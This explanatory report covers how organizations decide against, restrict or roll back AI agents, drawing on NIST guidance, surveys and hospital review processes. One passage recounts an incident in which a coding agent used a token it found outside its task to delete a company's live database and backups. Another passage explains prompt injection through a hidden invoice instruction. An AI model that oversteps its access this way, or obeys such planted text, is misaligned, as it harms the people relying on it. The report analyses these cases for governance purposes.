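# How organizations decide not to deploy an AI agent

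## What it means to decide against an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or accounts, over several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts an answer to the complaint is not. An organization considering an agent can launch it, restrict it, postpone the decision or decide against it. Deciding against it, called non-deployment here, means that the proposed agent will not go into real use in any form, whether or not anyone has built it.

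To deploy an agent, an organization combines a model with software, credentials, a task with some statement of where it ends, and a person who answers for the result. The model, which most organizations rent from a vendor, produces text that includes requests to use tools, for example to query a database or send an email. Ordinary software carries out these requests. Credentials, such as passwords or API tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password), determine what the requests can reach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to managing such systems, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Its central chapter, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), gives an organization's executive leadership responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

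A decision about an agent covers both the model and the access it is given. The same model may be acceptable with a credential that only lets it read orders and unacceptable with one that lets it move money.

### The possible outcomes

Suppose a furniture retailer is considering an agent to handle refunds. Its board has four choices.

| Outcome | Meaning | The retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The agent goes live with the permissions its sponsors proposed | The agent pays refunds on its own |
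| Restricted deployment | Launch with fewer permissions, fewer users or human approval of each action | The agent prepares refunds and a clerk releases each payment |
| Deferral | Postponement of the decision without a refusal | The board waits until its payment provider offers tokens with a spending limit |
| Non-deployment | The agent will not go into real use in any form | The board rules that no agent will handle refunds |

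The boundaries between these categories are not firm. If a clerk must approve every action, the retailer has launched something closer to a drafting tool than an agent, and someone who proposed full autonomy may reasonably feel that the board refused. This report still counts that as restricted deployment because the system goes into use. A deferral with no date can have the same effect as a refusal for years, without anyone having to give reasons. A refusal also applies only to the organization's official systems. Staff may keep using a tool that their employer has rejected or not approved, which is known as shadow use.

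Three related terms describe when a project stops. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system; for example, the retailer might reject the refund agent at the proposal stage. Abandonment is a decision to stop building or using a system. The retailer might end work on a prototype that keeps confusing exchanges with returns, or drop the finished agent after running it for a year. These first two definitions follow *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of abandoned AI systems. Rollback is the withdrawal of an agent after it has gone live, as when the retailer takes the agent offline three days after launch because it has paid forty customers twice. A rollback may be temporary; it becomes abandonment if the retailer decides not to bring the agent back. Non-development always results in non-deployment, but abandonment does so only if it comes before launch.

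None of these words implies that the decision was right. A wrongful refusal is a decision against a system that would have done more good than harm. Like a bad launch, it harms the retailer's customers, who wait longer for their refunds.

### What is different about agents

A model that only predicts or drafts does most of its harm through a person who relies on it, and that person has at least a chance to notice the mistake. An agent may act on its mistake before anyone can notice it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, builds its November 2026 guidance for bank examiners around this difference. (The guidance uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) OCC (2026) suggests that risk classification may rest on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical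 sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The guidance is advice to examiners and does not bind banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that it sets no supervisory expectations for them. Although people often treat the most sophisticated system as the most dangerous, the OCC's way of ranking risk seems right.

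An incident at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments, shows what the transfer of agency can involve. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single call, which took nine seconds by Crane's count, deleted the live database and its backups, which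 Railway kept on the same volume. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were.

Crane wrote his account as an injured party who had already contacted lawyers, and before the data was recovered, which a short news item reposted by techyes (2026) reports eventually happened. The same item advises caution about the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted as it did, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and he published the list as a confession. A model composes a plausible answer to such a question, and that answer is weak evidence of what caused the action. The permissions and the location of the backups are stronger evidence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) observes that Crane himself put more weight on these surrounding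 systems than on the model.

The PocketOS case combined two features of agents. First, some of their actions, such as deleting records, sending payments and publishing messages, cannot be undone, or can be undone only at great expense, so reviewing the agent's work the next morning is too late. Second, an agent may have access to several systems at once. Nobody at PocketOS decided to give a coding agent power over the live database, but the agent could read files, and one file held a token that worked everywhere. Anyone judging a proposed agent therefore has to consider everything it could reach, which may be much more than the proposal lists.

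The incident alone is an argument for restricting deployment rather than refusing it. Railway would have accepted the same call from a careless engineer. A token limited to web domains or a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would have prevented the deletion, and a backup kept elsewhere would have made the loss minor. The incident becomes an argument for refusal when an organization cannot find out what its tokens permit, or depends on a supplier that will not narrow those permissions.

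PocketOS had no attacker, but many agents will meet one because they read material that strangers write, such as emails, web pages and invoices. A model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. A sentence hidden in an invoice, telling the agent to forward the last fifty invoices to a certain address, can therefore act as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A drafting tool attacked this way produces a strange draft, but an agent that can both read the accounts and send email can leak information, even though each permission looked harmless alone. The attacker also chooses the moment and the wording, so a low error rate on ordinary documents is weak evidence of how the agent will handle an attack. The terms for such attacks are still settling, and NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic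 systems on 9 November 2026, announced in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with comments open until 18 December.

An agent can change after an organization approves it. A vendor can replace or adjust the model behind a service, so an agent that handled refunds well in March may handle them differently in June even if the retailer changes nothing. Some vendors let customers keep a fixed version for a while, which postpones the problem. NIST asks organizations to monitor third-party resources and pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. It also warns, in *Framing Risk* (2023), that a developer may measure risk differently from the organization using the system and may not disclose how. A decision to approve or refuse an agent therefore applies to one version, and an agent that failed on reliability last year may deserve another look.

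### Risk mapping, residual risk and the stage gate

Risk mapping means listing the ways a proposed system could cause harm in its intended setting, with their likelihood and severity. NIST asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including benefits, based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the team that built the system. NIST's *Govern* guidance describes a common way to combine the two numbers, which is to multiply them and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. If the refund agent overpays by $50 in one case out of a hundred, the expected loss is 50 cents per case. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance, per case, of wiping a customer ledger that would cost $2 million to rebuild, that adds an expected loss of $2 per case, four times as much. A trial of a thousand cases would turn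 up about ten overpayments and almost certainly no wiped ledger. The map therefore has to include harms that no trial is likely to show, even though their estimated likelihood will be close to a guess. NIST also cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, and that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't imply that it is either high or low.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards. NIST defines the term in two slightly different ways. *Framing Risk* defines it as the risk remaining after treatment. The *Core* defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which, taken literally, leaves out whatever remains of a risk that a safeguard has only reduced. The first definition is the useful one for this decision, which depends on comparing residual risk with risk tolerance, meaning the organization's readiness to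 bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The estimate of residual risk depends heavily on how effective each safeguard is assumed to be. A token without permission to delete anything reduces risk whatever the model does, but written instructions depend on the model following them. PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". A risk map that treats them as fully effective will understate residual risk.

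A stage gate is a scheduled review at which a project must win approval before it receives money for its next stage. The practice comes from product development. The refund agent might face one gate before anyone builds a prototype, another before a trial with real customers and a third before launch. Stopping is an ordinary outcome of these reviews, so nobody has to call a special meeting to oppose a colleague's project. The reviews are also a natural place for no-go conditions, which are findings written down in advance that will end the project if they occur. One such condition would be that the payment provider cannot issue a token with a spending limit.

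### Where NIST places the go/no-go decision

The *Core* divides the management of AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The decision whether to go ahead appears in two of them. Map establishes the system's context and lists its impacts. After completing it, users of the framework should know enough about the system's likely effects to make an "initial go/no-go decision" about its design, development or deployment. NIST's suggested actions for Map include writing down the task, the minimum functionality and the benefits, and checking whether an approach without AI would give a more trustworthy outcome. Deciding against the system at this point, before anything is built, is non-development.

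The second place is Manage 1.1, which comes after testing has produced some evidence. It calls for organizations to determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". There is little reason to proceed with an agent that fails at its purpose, but one that does its job well may still have to be stopped because nobody can make its access safe. Since the wording covers both development and deployment, a decision not to proceed can mean abandoning a half-built system or withdrawing a live one.

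NIST's strongest language is in *Framing Risk*. When a system presents unacceptable negative risk, with significant harm imminent, severe harm already occurring or catastrophic risk present, NIST says its development and use should stop safely "until risks can be sufficiently managed". The word "until" makes this a suspension, which in this report's terms is closer to deferral or rollback than to a final refusal. The closest NIST comes to a final refusal is in Manage 1.3, which lists avoiding a risk as a possible response, along with mitigating, transferring and accepting it.

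The NIST framework allows for a decision not to deploy in two places, but leaves nearly everything about that decision to the organization. NIST states that it does not prescribe risk tolerance, and without a tolerance there is no threshold for "unacceptable" risk. The framework also sets no stage gates, and its actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered sequence. An organization could follow it in good faith and never turn anything down. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising version 1.0, so the wording may change.

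### Why refusals are hard to study

It is hard to establish how often organizations decide against an AI agent, because systems that are never deployed leave few public records. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the PocketOS deletion that holds a news report titled *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). A company that considered the same coding agent that month and declined it would have no entry. It may have recorded the decision in meeting minutes, but it has no reason to publish them. Chappidi and Singh note that most research on abandoned AI also concerns systems that had already gone into use. Wrongful refusals are even harder to find, because the customers who would have received their refunds a week earlier do not know that anyone considered the agent.

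## How many AI projects are stopped, and when

Published figures for how often AI projects fail or stop range from 18% to 95%, largely because they count different things. Some are percentages of projects, and others are percentages of companies. Some include only projects that ended before launch, while others include only systems that were withdrawn after launch. None of them measures the share of proposed agents that organizations turn down.

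### One portfolio, three rates

This invented example shows how much the definition of "cancelled" can change the result. Suppose a bank takes 100 agent projects to a proof of concept, a small working version that tests the idea, and reviews them a year later. The last three columns show which projects count as "cancelled" under three definitions.

| What became of the project | Projects | Refused over risk | Stopped before launch | Not in use after a year |
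|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at a review because of residual risk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropped before launch over cost, data or performance | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Still in trial | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Launched, then withdrawn | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Live | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **"Cancellation rate"** | **100** | **5%** | **40%** | **75%** |

All three rates are correct. The 40% rate comes closest to measuring non-deployment, provided that someone decided to drop the 35 projects and they didn't just run out of money or attention. Other denominators give other rates. The bank withdrew 10 of the 35 agents it launched, or 29%. If a survey asks whether the bank has ever cancelled an AI project, its fifty cancellations count as a single yes, just as one cancellation would.

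### The S&P survey

The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). The average organization scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. The newer figures come from a much-quoted online survey of 1,006 people, conducted between 21 October and 25 November 2024 by 451 Research, a part of S&P Global that sells technology research to subscribers. The 17% figure comes from a survey of 1,001 people a year earlier. S&P Global describes the newer group as mid-level and senior IT and business professionals in North America and Europe.

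S&P asked respondents what percentage of their organization's AI projects in proof of concept were abandoned before production, "to the best of your knowledge". Each company's figure is therefore one employee's estimate, and it covers AI of every kind. An IT employee at a manufacturer told S&P's interviewers, "We are constantly pushing the brakes on any AI goals". Those goals came mostly from senior executives, and the team saw no benefit that outweighed the cost of integration. Refusals like these are missing from the 46% if they came before a proof of concept, because the question covers only projects that had reached that stage.

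Early screening may lower the abandonment rate. Companies with below-average failure rates considered an average of 4.9 factors when choosing projects, compared with 4.2 at companies with above-average rates. More of them also considered whether data was available (54% against 42%). This is only a correlation between survey answers, but it fits the idea that companies that reject more projects early have fewer to abandon later. However, a low abandonment rate could equally mean that a company never stops projects once they start.

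The jump from 17% to 42% partly reflects S&P Global's choice to count companies that abandon most of their proofs of concept. A company that drops 48% of them one year and 52% the next has barely changed, but it is counted only in the second year. There was probably some real change, since S&P Global calls the rise a departure from an earlier downward trend and links it to the rush to deliver generative AI. But the share of projects dropped may have risen much less than the share of companies.

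Some later reports misstate these figures. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, June 2025) presented the 42% as the result for "so far this year", although the respondents had answered in autumn 2024. The software company Anaconda wrote that the average organization abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept in 2025, up from 17% in 2024. However, the 46% is a share of projects and the 17% is a share of companies, so they don't show that abandonment nearly tripled.

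S&P has since run the survey again. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that many projects are stuck in limited deployment, although companies see most projects as delivering value. The stuck projects resemble the 25 that the invented bank still has in trial, because nobody has refused them and some may never get a decision.

The 95% at the top of the range comes from a report by MIT's NANDA initiative. According to Estrada (2025), about 5% of the AI pilots it covered achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure is not a count of stopped projects, and a pilot with no visible effect on profit can continue for years.

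### Companies that have cancelled at least one project

Several surveys from 2026 count companies that have cancelled any AI work, however little. International Business Times' *Most Tech Leaders Have Canceled an AI Project Over Legacy System Limits* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a study in which 84% of chief information officers and chief technology officers said that legacy systems, the older software that a company still depends on, had caused their organization to cancel an AI pilot. Wakefield Research surveyed 945 of these executives in 19 countries, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. GFT Technologies, a digital transformation company that stands to gain when executives blame their old systems, sponsored the study. Legacy systems are still a plausible obstacle, especially for agents, which have to act through a company's existing systems.

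Large companies run many pilots, which pushes the 84% figure up. If a company runs *n* pilots and cancels each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it cancels at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cancellation rate of about 17% per pilot would produce the 84% if each company ran 10 pilots, and about 9% would produce it if each ran 20. Those numbers of pilots are realistic. beSpacific's *Omdia’s 2025 AI Market Maturity Survey Data* reports that 40% of enterprises surveyed by the analyst firm Omdia were running 6 to 20 proofs of concept and another 18% were running 21 to 50. The calculation is rough because real pilots are not independent and companies differ. Still, 84% of companies could have cancelled a pilot over legacy systems even if most pilots were not cancelled for that reason.

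SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems, surveyed enterprises about AI agents in particular. Its press release of 17 November, *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), gives unclear business value as the reason for abandonment. In the same survey, 85% said they were prepared to scale AI agents. The 54% is a share of enterprises, so it doesn't show what share of agent projects ended.

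*AI Rollback* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports the lowest figure. In a survey by the company CambrianEdge.ai, 18% of organizations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives after quality failures and adoption problems. Only 69% of businesses in the survey used AI, so the sample seems to include some with no AI projects to abandon. GFT's respondents all worked at large companies. These differences could account for much of the gap between 18% and 84%, even if projects fail at similar rates in both groups.

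### Agents withdrawn after launch

The most direct evidence about agents concerns rollbacks. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live customer-facing agent (Mitchell, 2026, *Sinch survey finds 74% of firms rolled back AI agents*). TechRadar specifies that these enterprises had withdrawn at least one agent on governance grounds. Sinch, which sells customer communications services, sponsored the survey, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

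Accounts of the survey differ on which organizations the 74% figure covers. Mitchell reports that 74% of all enterprises had withdrawn a live agent, while CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* reports 74% of those that had deployed one. At the time, 62% of organizations had agents live. If CXM is right, at least 46% of all the organizations had withdrawn an agent (74% of 62%), and more if some had withdrawn their only one. If Mitchell is right, at least 12% had withdrawn an agent and had none left in service (74% minus 62%). Withdrawal is common in either case, and CXM reports rates from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services.

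Among organizations with the most mature governance, 81% had withdrawn at least one agent. Sinch takes this as a sign of strong governance, which may be right, since a company that doesn't monitor its agent has little reason to withdraw it. But companies with mature governance may also have launched more agents, which would make them more likely to have withdrawn one even if they were no more vigilant than the rest.

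According to CX Dive, nearly a third of organizations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause of a rollback. Another 22% named hallucination (false output presented as fact) or risk to the brand, and 16% could not diagnose what had gone wrong. A risk map drawn up before launch should include data exposure, hallucination and brand risk, and a trial could show whether the organization's logs are good enough to diagnose failures. The survey does not show how often organizations decide against launching an agent, because every agent in the 74% had already gone live.

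### Gartner's 40%

The best-known number about agents comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The forecast's deadline is still a year away. In the same press release, Gartner describes polling 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organizations had invested in agentic AI, but this poll provides no evidence about cancellation.

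The forecast also covers a loosely defined set of projects. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were genuine, and that many others had relabelled chatbots and assistants, so some of the cancelled projects will involve no agent. The report in Cyprus Mail (2025) opens with cost and unclear value and leaves out risk controls, the only one of the three reasons for cancellation that concerns safety.

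Gartner (2026) has since predicted that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents in production. The figure is almost the same as in its earlier forecast, but it is a share of enterprises rather than projects and concerns agents that are already live. It also includes demotion, which amounts to a move to restricted deployment.

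Nobody appears to have measured the share of agentic projects cancelled since Gartner's 2025 forecast. The closest result comes from *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026), where 71% of respondents said that fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. That could be consistent with Gartner's forecast or with a higher cancellation rate, but agents that have not reached long-term production may still be in trial.

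### Cancelled systems on the public record

Collections of known cases describe individual projects in more detail than surveys do, including the stage at which each system stopped, but they lack the percentages that surveys give. One of the largest for the public sector is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies how governments and companies use data. It identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The lab asked experts in each country for examples and searched media reports and government documents, mainly during 2020. Most of the systems scored, matched or identified people, for example to detect benefit fraud or recognize faces, and few would count as agents.

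Of the 61 cases, 31 ended after the system had gone into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, though some of these may have followed unreported police trials. Excluding the bans and moratoriums, 31 of 43 systems (72%) stopped only after they had gone into use. But systems dropped during development are seldom made public, so this doesn't show that most public bodies stop late.

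The researchers recorded every factor that influenced each decision, so the categories overlap. The most common factor was government doubt about the system's effectiveness, in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigation to 24 and legal action to 19. Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination contributed to 13. Once a system was in use, officials seldom cancelled it because of their own doubts alone. Of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery system, ran for nearly four years before the government stopped it. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of a predictive policing system during a trial, and used the findings in deciding not to adopt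 it.

Redden and colleagues could not calculate a cancellation rate, because most governments they studied kept no public register of automated systems. In January 2025, Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, citing an investigation by the *Guardian*. They included tools to improve staff training, speed up disability payments and modernize communications. Two months earlier, the department had presented two of them as examples of what AI could do. This case doesn't give a cancellation rate either, without a count of all the prototypes the department tried. It does show that a large public body can stop AI projects at the prototype stage, and that the public may learn of it only through a newspaper.

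### Why insiders give different reasons

Chappidi and Singh studied the abandonment of AI systems using both public cases and the accounts of people who build them. They first reviewed research, journalism, and industry and civil society reports. An initial search produced 48 useful sources, the references in those led to 32 more, and searches on particular topics added another 80. From these 160 sources they drew up six categories of reasons for not building a system or for abandoning it. The list doesn't indicate how often each reason stops a project.

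Chappidi and Singh then applied the categories to two sets of cases. The first came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public catalogue of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing the responsible organization's response for words such as "termination", "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They removed 52, some because no AI system was involved and others because the system had only been changed or had later returned to use. That left 91 abandonments, about 4% of the catalogue. This is not an abandonment rate for AI in general, because the catalogue lists systems involved in incidents or controversies and its entries may not record what happened later.

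The second set came from a survey of practitioners recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn and Slack. After people with no relevant role were excluded, 28 respondents remained. They described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped, and 23 whose development they considered justified.

The table counts the cases in which each category played a part. A case can appear in several rows, and the survey column combines the 12 abandoned systems with the 5 that continued. Four of the repository counts differ between the paper's text and its summary table, so this table shows both figures, with the one from the text first.

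| Category | Examples | Repository, of 91 | Survey, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, staff or activists | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Missing data, poor performance, low use in a pilot | 26 or 23 | 14 |
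| Organizational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise, cheaper to buy | 4 | 9 |

The discrepancy over development challenges may arise because the text counts 26 such cases, 23 of which involved model performance. The paper's appendix also categorizes one survey case differently from the main tables, which shifts four of the survey counts by one. Neither problem affects the main contrast, which is that ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but only 3 of the 17 survey cases.

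Much of the contrast comes from how cases enter each collection, since the repository exists to record harm and controversy. The systems in the two groups were also abandoned at different stages. In the repository, 77 of the 91 systems were already deployed when their owners abandoned them. Of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey, only one stopped at deployment. Four ended while the team was still defining the problem, two during data collection, three at model evaluation and two at retraining. A project at the definition stage has no users to discriminate against and no outside critics, but it may already have budget problems.

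Outsiders and insiders also see different parts of the same decision. Stanford researchers took a language model called Alpaca offline after critics raised concerns about misinformation, but a university spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Someone relying on press coverage would tend to record an ethical concern as the reason, while someone relying on the university's statement would record cost. Both may have mattered, and an organization may find cost easier to give as a reason in public.

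The AIAAIC's focus on harm probably matters more than public visibility, because Redden and colleagues also worked from public cases but found doubts about effectiveness more often than any other factor. For someone deciding on a proposed agent, the practitioners' reasons are probably the better guide, since most of their projects stopped before launch. But 12 abandoned systems are far too few for reliable percentages, and practitioners may be reluctant to report ethical problems in their own work.

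The practitioners' cases also suggest that some projects stop later than they need to. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse, but stopped while defining the problem because it found that it could not measure what it wanted to predict. Two other teams, one detecting fraudulent cryptocurrency users and one working on a scientific task, also lacked reliable examples of the right answer, but gave up only after they had begun building models. Checking for such examples first would have saved them work.

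In one of the five cases that went ahead against the respondent's judgment, the respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might hallucinate, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most of the practitioners said their organizations had no set process for deciding whether to build an AI system.

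## How often a risk review ends in a refusal

Most organizations in Chappidi and Singh's survey have no set process for deciding on AI systems, so they have no formal refusals to count. Some hospitals do, and three have published how many decisions they made and how most of them turned out. Of 37 decisions, six are known to have ended with the hospital holding a proposal back before launch, and only one of those six had a stated reason close to risk. Most of the systems predicted or detected something, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and left any action to staff. None of the hospitals published a separate count for agents. Reviews of agents might end in refusal more often, since staff have less chance to catch an agent's mistakes.

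### How Stanford's assessment works

The most detailed account comes from Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, whose data science team developed an assessment called FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models). *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and was written by people who built and run it. An assessment has up to three stages, in which the team works out whether a system is worth deploying, then how to deploy it, and then how to measure its effects.

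The first stage can begin before anyone has trained a model. A requester, usually a clinician, researcher or vendor, proposes a use to the team. Together they define the problem and identify the patients it affects and any existing alternatives. They also diagram the workflow and mark each point where the model's output would lead to an action.

The team then uses an open-source tool called APLUS to simulate how useful the model would be in that workflow. Its inputs are the model's accuracy, how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and the capacity of the staff who would act on the output. Capacity can matter as much as accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a model flags 40 patients a day as likely to return to hospital, and 12 of them would. If nurses can call only 10 of the 40 and pick them at random, they will reach an average of 3 of the 12, so the hospital gets a quarter of the benefit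 it would get if they could call all 40.

The financial projection compares the proposed system with current practice. It includes the cost of the software, the staff needed to act on its output, and the resulting care. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of over $200,000 for integrating a single model into a workflow, so a system that would help few patients is harder to justify.

The first stage also includes an ethical review based on interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives. The questions cover responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoidance of harm and patients' autonomy. For example, interviewers ask who will be responsible for the model's performance, whether it may work better for some groups of patients, and whether staff can switch it off. They look especially for disagreements between the three groups of interviewees about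 how the system should work.

A Stanford lab called HEAL-AI now carries out the ethical reviews. The lab interviews 8 to 10 people about each tool and aims to finish within 30 days, according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. It also consults a standing panel of patients on questions such as how to balance false alarms against missed cases in a predictive tool. The panel has 14 members and holds monthly focus groups, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026).

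The results go to the Data Science Executive Committee, where hospital and medical school leaders meet monthly to decide which proposals should go further. Stanford's chief medical information officer says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that top executives sit on the governance committees themselves rather than delegating the work. If the data science team recommends against a proposal, it also discusses with the requesters what might change the recommendation, so a negative answer can be closer to a deferral than to a final refusal.

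A proposal that passes the first stage can still fail later. In the second stage, the team may find that the hospital lacks the necessary infrastructure. The third stage includes a plan for a "silent" deployment, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output. This happens before any trial in which staff act on the output.

### The first six proposals

By 2024 the team had completed first-stage assessments of six proposals, and two had advanced to implementation.

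| Proposal | Patients a year | Financial projection | Example of an ethical concern | Result and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | About 1,400 | Sustainable | Meant to help non-white and female patients, but most patients screened would be white | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | Unclear who would manage the use of the scores | Did not advance; no reason given |
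| Avoiding unplanned emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs external support | May favour patients who already seek care more often | Did not advance; cost of new nurses too high for the number of patients |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs external support | Other patients might have less access to heart tests | Did not advance; too few patients for the cost |
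| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Could raise patients' bills | Advanced |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs external support | Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting | Did not advance; cost of missed cases too high relative to the benefits |

Callahan and colleagues raise concerns about both proposals that advanced, but do not report that ethical concerns stopped any of the six proposals. The committee tended to favour projects that would benefit many patients, looked financially sustainable, and raised ethical concerns that the hospital could monitor or fix by changing the workflow. The ethical review mostly produced conditions for going ahead.

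The calcium proposal doesn't fit this pattern well. It would have affected about four times as many patients as the arterial disease proposal, and the team expected it to be financially sustainable. Uncertainty about who would manage the scores may have held it back, or it may just have been waiting for resources.

In the sepsis proposal, the financial reason included a risk to patients. The model would have missed some patients with sepsis, and the projection counted those misses as costs, such as those from longer hospital stays, but a missed case also harms the patient. The team had also noted that it was unclear what "safety testing" would mean for this system. Someone tallying the stated reasons would still record the case under cost.

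Six proposals are too few to establish a rate. If the committee had a one-in-three chance of refusing each proposal on ethical grounds, independently of the others, the chance of no such refusal in six would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. The results are therefore compatible with a committee that would refuse a substantial share of proposals on ethical grounds over the long run.

The team also received a request to assess GPT-4, a language model, for drafting replies to patients' messages. The team decided that a simulation and a financial projection were unnecessary and reviewed only the ethical considerations, "so the project could proceed to a pilot phase". The wording suggests the team expected a pilot from the start.

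Later accounts of the process don't include newer numbers. HEAL-AI writes that it sometimes helps the organization say no, because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits or because the benefits are too modest, but it doesn't say how often. It has also published three sample ethics reports (Stanford HEAL-AI, *Resources*). The lab's co-director, Michelle Mello, told a congressional subcommittee that in most cases its recommendations strengthen the plans for monitoring and training rather than halt deployment (Mello (2025), in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*). This implies that a few recommendations did halt a deployment.

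A new total would also cover a different set of proposals. Stanford now decides first whether a proposal needs a FURM assessment, and a tool that transcribes online meetings would not need one, according to *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Screening out easy cases would raise the refusal rate even if the committee became no stricter.

### Counts from two other hospitals

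UC Davis Health in California and UW Health in Wisconsin have published counts that allow a rough comparison with Stanford's.

| Hospital system | Decisions | Went ahead | Known to be held back before launch | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Health Care | 6 | 2 | 4 | Cost or scale (3), none given (1) |
| UC Davis Health | 20 | 14 | 1 | Lack of support within the organization |
| UW Health | 11 | 10 | 1 | Poor performance |

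The UC Davis figures come from *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) and cover the period since its oversight committee began work in March 2021. Some of the 14 approvals depended on a successful pilot. The committee also decommissioned one model because of questions about whether its variables were fair. That leaves four models with no reported outcome, or five if the decommissioned model was one of the 14. The committee could therefore have refused from 1 to 6 of the 20 models before launch, or 5% to 30%.

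The UC Davis committee stopped only one model over a risk to patients, and that model had apparently already gone into use, as had most of the public-sector systems that Redden and colleagues studied. The committee considers whether a proposal fits the organization's goals and has the support it needs before it reviews safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. A proposal rejected for lack of support may therefore also have had safety problems that the committee never assessed.

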